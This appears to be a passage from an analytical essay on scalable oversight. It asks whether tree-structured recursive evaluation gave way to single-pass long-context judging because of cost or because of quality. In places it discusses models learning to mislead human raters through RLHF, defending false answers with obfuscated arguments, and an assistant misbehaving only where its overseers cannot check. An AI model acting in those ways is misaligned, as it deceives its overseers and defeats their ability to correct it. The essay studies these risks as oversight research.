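Deep rubrics are still used. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the replication test to other sciences and scores submissions with a weighted tree in which, as in the original, only the leaves need judgment. In Anthropic's monitoring system, a model merges model-written notes, but only once. None of these systems passes notes up through three or four levels of model calls, as OpenAI's book experiment did. They are a small selection of published work, though, and companies may use deeper trees internally.

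For research replication, at least one group has moved to the coarser judgments that Starace and colleagues expected. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) replaces hundreds of leaves with five broad questions, such as whether the experiment tests what the paper describes and whether the agent behaved honestly. The judge gets the agent's code, its full record and the same tools and computing resources, so it can look for evidence itself instead of relying on preselected files.

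## Did decomposition lose on cost or on quality?

The claim that decomposition lost ground because it cost too much, and not because it judged badly, depends on four premises:

1. Single-pass evaluation displaced tree-structured evaluation.
2. The tree cost more than the single pass.
3. The tree judged at least as well.
4. Developers chose the single pass because of the difference in cost.

The fourth doesn't follow from the other three, since developers can drop a cheap, accurate method because they no longer need it or because the people who worked on it have left.

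Safety researchers discuss choices like this in terms of *competitiveness*, meaning whether a safety method costs little enough and works well enough for a developer to choose it over the plain alternative. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system can do the work people want from advanced AI.

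The cost of judging outputs during training affects training competitiveness, but a finished summarizer runs without those evaluations. Performance competitiveness is largely about quality. In the version of iterated amplification that Hubinger analyzes, the model would in the limit imitate an enormous tree of people consulting each other, so its performance depends on whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones. If some problems need an insight that no tree of people can reproduce, the model will fall short however little the tree costs. So agreeing that decomposition wasn't competitive wouldn't settle whether the reason was cost or quality.

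### Was there anything to displace?

There is no public record of a developer that routinely used tree-structured evaluation and then stopped, although the word "displaced" suggests that developers once relied on it. OpenAI's book experiment seems to be the only large public example of training on judgments at three or four levels. Two years after that experiment, Jan Leike, who had managed the book team with Paul Christiano, still described the methods of scalable oversight as ideas in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), and said that researchers didn't know how well they worked.

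An undated forum question, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, reports that a course text from the training organization BlueDot Impact gives the impression that the field has moved on. It also says that Ought became largely inactive because its attempts at factored cognition failed. If that account is right, one of the main groups working on decomposition stopped because of the poor quality of its results. But the question also points out that Ought wanted subproblems that each take little time, which amplification doesn't require.

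Others are still interested in the broader idea of AI-assisted supervision. In a forum post about a Google DeepMind paper (*rohinmshah's shortform*), rohinmshah rejects the view that none of the paper's methods could scale to powerful AI. He names "Amplified Oversight", the company's term for using AI to help people supervise AI, as one of the clearest counterexamples. The post doesn't show that the company runs deep trees of evaluations.

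In the clearest public case of a switch away from decomposition, an Anthropic customer stopped having its code-review agent work in chunks, citing quality. But Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long requests in the same month, so we can't tell from the testimonial how much quality and price each contributed.

Developers still split verdicts into rubrics, and Anthropic's monitoring system still summarizes summaries when the records don't fit into one context window. The single pass has replaced decomposition only for reading texts that used to be too long for a model's context window but now fit.

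### Cheaper than people, dearer than one call

In the book experiment, the decomposition tree needed less than a fiftieth of the human time per label that it took to have a person read the book and judge the output. Decomposition was therefore the more efficient method in human time, the measure that mattered in 2021.

Premise 2 became a question about model calls only once context windows had grown and models were doing the reading. At flat prices, summarizing with the 2021 tree costs about 2.5 times as much as summarizing in a single pass. Larger chunks cut the difference to about 15%, and long-context surcharges or a small model at the leaves can make the tree cheaper. The premise holds for deep trees with small leaves, but not for many of the trees people would build now.

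Even the 224-call tree wouldn't cost much by the standards of a large training project. When the calls evaluate a summary, it costs about $3.25 more per book than a single pass, and the seven-call tree costs about 19 cents more. For 100,000 evaluations, the number of labels in the book experiment, the extra cost is about $325,000 for the 224-call tree and $19,000 for the seven-call tree. Reinforcement learning can need many more evaluations than that, and a slow tree can also delay training. Still, a developer who believed the tree gave clearly better verdicts could probably afford the seven-call version.

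### The tree as a writer and as a judge

A model trained on whole books would probably write better summaries than the tree, provided that someone can supply the labels. With the whole book in its window, the model can connect any two passages. Wu and colleagues mention mystery novels, in which a small detail turns out to matter many chapters later. A leaf summary of the early chapter may omit that detail because nothing in the chapter shows that it matters, and no later step in the tree can recover it.

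One test by Wu and colleagues shows the loss near the root. They gave their model's summaries of books and film scripts to a separate question-answering model and asked it questions from the NarrativeQA benchmark. Its answers scored 21.0 for word overlap with the reference answers when it used the summaries from one level below the root, and 18.5 when it used only the root's summary. The root's summary is shorter by design, so some loss was inevitable, but a judge at the root would need these kinds of facts. The best earlier system in the comparison, which searched the original text, scored 32.0. That gap is harder to interpret because the systems used different question-answering models, and Wu and colleagues suspect that theirs was a main bottleneck.

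A more flexible tree could recover some of the information this one lost. For example, if the summary of chapter 1 left out a character who reappears in chapter 2, the model working on chapter 2 could query a model that had chapter 1 in its context. The book experiment had no such queries because a fixed program made all the splits. Each query would add a call and some waiting, and a few hundred of them per book would add up. This makes it hard to separate premises 2 and 3, since reducing the information lost by OpenAI's fairly cheap tree would have made it more expensive.

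Training adds a problem that a ready-made model doesn't have. Each round of training changes the notes the model writes, so above the leaves it works from inputs unlike those it was trained on. Wu and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift* and say it gets worse toward the root, although they didn't measure it systematically. A single-pass model avoids it because the text of a book doesn't change between rounds.

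Wu and colleagues say their main interest was in helping people give feedback on tasks that are very hard to evaluate, and none of this shows that the experiment failed at that. In their tree, the work needed for one label stays about the same whether the book has 200 passages or 2,000, and a book ten times as long needs only about one more level. A developer who just wants good summaries may prefer another method, but someone who expects tasks to involve more text than any person can read has a reason to accept worse summaries for a while.

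Premise 3 is untested for evaluation. No public experiment appears to compare recursive decomposition with a single pass for judging the same long outputs, with the same models and budget. The closest results are mixed. A grader given the right chunk of a novel did far better than one given the whole text, but judging criteria separately was about as accurate as judging them together.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. In the 2023 talk, Leike proposed a way to measure whether AI assistance helps people judge outputs: inserting a flaw into a copy of each real output, showing the evaluator only one version, and checking whether the evaluator finds the flaw. The same test would work for two automated judges. Some flaws should be in one place and others spread over many pages, since the two methods tend to miss different kinds. The main difficulty, which an audience member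 raised, is that a judge might detect traces of the tampering without noticing the flaw.

### Why developers may have moved on

No laboratory appears to have said publicly that it gave up tree-structured evaluation because of its cost. The fullest relevant account is a talk about experiments at OpenAI, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), and none of those experiments involves a deep tree.

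One of them trained models to write critiques, which Leike describes as one of the simplest possible techniques for scalable oversight. People inserted bugs into answers to coding questions, and a model learned to point them out. The trained critic missed far fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. Leike put the improvement at roughly what a thirtyfold increase in pretraining compute would give. The harder test was whether the critic helped people. They had to tell correct programs from faulty ones without running them, and they did better on average with the critic's help, but the difference was small enough to be noise. (In earlier work on summaries, critiques did help people find more flaws.)

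A team that can't yet show that one level of assistance makes people's verdicts more accurate has little reason to build three more. This is an inference from the experiments; Leike doesn't give it as a reason for abandoning decomposition trees. If it's right, doubts about quality came before any calculation of cost.

#### Longer windows

Longer context windows are the most obvious rival explanation, and they can explain why few people went back to recursive decomposition for books. But they came too late to explain why the team that had used it turned to something else. Leike was already presenting critiques as the thing to work on in February 2023, and no commercial context window could hold an average book from the OpenAI experiment until November of that year.

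Long context windows also haven't removed the need for decomposition everywhere. Epoch AI estimates that eight months of computer use recorded as screenshots would take ten billion tokens, enough to fill 10,000 windows of a million tokens each.

#### Labels from models

The tree's fiftyfold saving in human time disappears when a model supplies the labels, as it does in several of the 2026 training methods described earlier. This explanation fits the public record better than premise 4 does. Cost still matters in it, but because the tree's rival became cheap once it no longer required a person who had read the book, not because the tree became too expensive to run.

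#### Paying people to read everything

A developer could also pay people to do the whole evaluation instead of using a tree or a model judge. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that much of the older alignment work is necessary only if reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings, is "prohibitively sample-inefficient". If a model can learn from a few ratings, the developer can afford to pay more for each one.

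Suppose a model has already learned from many ratings of short texts and needs only 1,000 ratings of very long texts. A budget of $2 million allows $2,000 per rating, which buys about ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time at $200 an hour. If time mattered more than money, 100 engineers could each spend five working days per rating and finish all 1,000 in 50 working days, but this would cost $8 million.

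Books would be much cheaper. The FABLES annotators earned about $18 an hour, so 13 hours of reading and summarizing one book would cost about $236, and 1,000 books would cost about $236,000. If 1,000 whole-book labels had been enough in 2021, producing them by hand would have taken about half as long as the labeling for the tree, by Wu and colleagues' estimate.

This calculation depends entirely on the number 1,000, which no published experiment seems to have tested for long texts. The question also had no practical effect at the time, because no model could have processed the whole book that the label was about. But the calculation weakens the idea that recursive decomposition was the only affordable way to get human judgment on long material.

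Cheap labels may be less useful when they come from people who can't judge the work. Leike describes experiments in which a small model learned a task from correct labels, then labeled new examples for a larger model to train on. The larger model did noticeably better than the small one on ordinary language tasks, but barely better at predicting which answer people prefer. Leike takes this as some evidence that RLHF won't keep working once models know more than the people rating them, but notes that people aren't small models. A $2,000 label avoids part of this problem because an expert can often find out in ten hours whether the work is right, though it doesn't help when no expert could tell.

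#### Rewards that need no judge

Much of the effort may have gone to tasks that a program can check. In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward models of the time "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He argued that a game has a clear winner, whereas nobody knows how to give an objective reward for summarizing an article. Since then, developers have relied heavily on mathematics and programming problems, which need neither recursive decomposition nor a single long-context pass to evaluate because a program can check the answer or run the code.

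In the podcast episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman said he expected almost any training on long projects to make models much better at them, whether developers supervised the final output or each step. If simple methods still bring large gains, developers have less reason to try complicated ones.

Checkable rewards explain where the attention went, but they leave the original problem unsolved for reports, plans and anything else that a program can't score. They can also come too late, because measuring a plan's result requires carrying it out. Leike's example is whether an agent's actions would harm a person, which nobody should find out by letting the agent act. Someone has to judge such plans in advance, and may reject good ones whose merits the agent understands better. That makes the system less useful, which is again a loss of performance competitiveness.

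#### People and priorities

The managers of the book experiment moved on to other work. Christiano returned to alignment theory. By July 2023, Leike was co-leading OpenAI's new superalignment team, which had a four-year deadline and planned, in part, to build an AI system that could do alignment research at a human level (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). A year later, he spoke of the work at OpenAI in the past tense. It is not on record whether these changes had anything to do with what happened to tree-structured evaluation.

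### A long window solves length, not difficulty

People who still see a use for decomposition can accept most of this and reply that it concerns only length. A judge model with a million-token window can process an entire codebase and still fail to determine whether it is safe to run. A longer window doesn't help if the faulty line was already in context and the judge failed to flag it.

In Leike's 2023 talk, the levels of recursion depend on how hard tasks are to evaluate. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks on their own. At each later level, they need help from an assistant trained on tasks from the level below. Suppose a model writes a program and an assistant reports a possible bug. If a person can confirm the bug by looking at the line, one assistant is enough. If proving the bug requires a complicated test, the person may need a second assistant to check the test. The steps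 would be the same for a 200-line program, which has fit in a context window for years.

The book experiment provides little evidence about this kind of recursion. A labeler can easily understand any page of a novel, and the main difficulty with the whole book was its length. The experiment's tree showed how to divide up reading, and longer context windows have since made much of that unnecessary. Dividing up a judgment that nobody can make alone is a different problem, and the size of the context window hardly matters to it.

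A judge that was given too little text can look like one that was outwitted. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reexamined a paper reporting that models trained with RLHF learned to mislead people. In one of that paper's experiments, models answered questions about a story. During training, the judge received the question, two possible answers and an argument, but not the story. It couldn't reward correct answers, so it probably rewarded arguments that sounded plausible. A longer input that included the story might have fixed this. Here, a question counts as difficult only if the judge has the story and still can't tell which answer is correct.

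Critics of decomposition can answer that a tree of weak judgments may also fail when a flaw takes an expert to recognize, because a weak judge will miss it at a leaf just as it would in the full text. Splitting helps only if someone finds a smaller question that the judge can answer.

The obfuscated arguments problem is a harder version of this objection. A model can defend a false answer with a long argument in which every step looks plausible and one is wrong. An honest opponent may know that the answer is false without knowing which step is wrong. In the earlier tree, which has 625 questions at the bottom, a debate follows a single path down. If neither side knows where the error is and the path is effectively random, the debate has a 1 in 625 chance of ending on it. Evaluating the whole tree would cover the bad step at full cost, but would catch the error only if the judge at that leaf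 could recognize it.

Leike's talk also raises a problem of trust. From level two upward, assistants do work that people can't check directly, so it is hard to know when to believe them. An assistant might also learn to recognize tasks that are too hard for its current overseers and misbehave only on those. Spending more on model calls doesn't obviously help with that.

One OpenAI experiment gives an idea of how much making solutions easier to judge can reduce performance. In *checkability training*, as Leike describes it, one model tried to solve grade-school math problems correctly and convince a small verifier model. Another tried to convince the same verifier of wrong solutions, and the verifier learned to tell the two apart. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge a solution became more accurate and needed less time. Training the solver only to be correct made them less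 accurate. But the solver trained to be checkable performed well below what the model could have achieved. Leike thought the mistake was to make the model do all its thinking in a form the verifier could follow. He suggested letting it think freely first and then write the readable solution, which the team hadn't tried.

Most evaluations may also not need deep trees. When someone at the 2023 talk asked about stopping at level two, Leike agreed that it would go a long way. Level two covers all the work whose flaws people can confirm once an assistant points them out. A person or a strong model could do that with the whole text in view and one layer of helpers, and it would be hard to say whether this is a tree or an assisted single pass.
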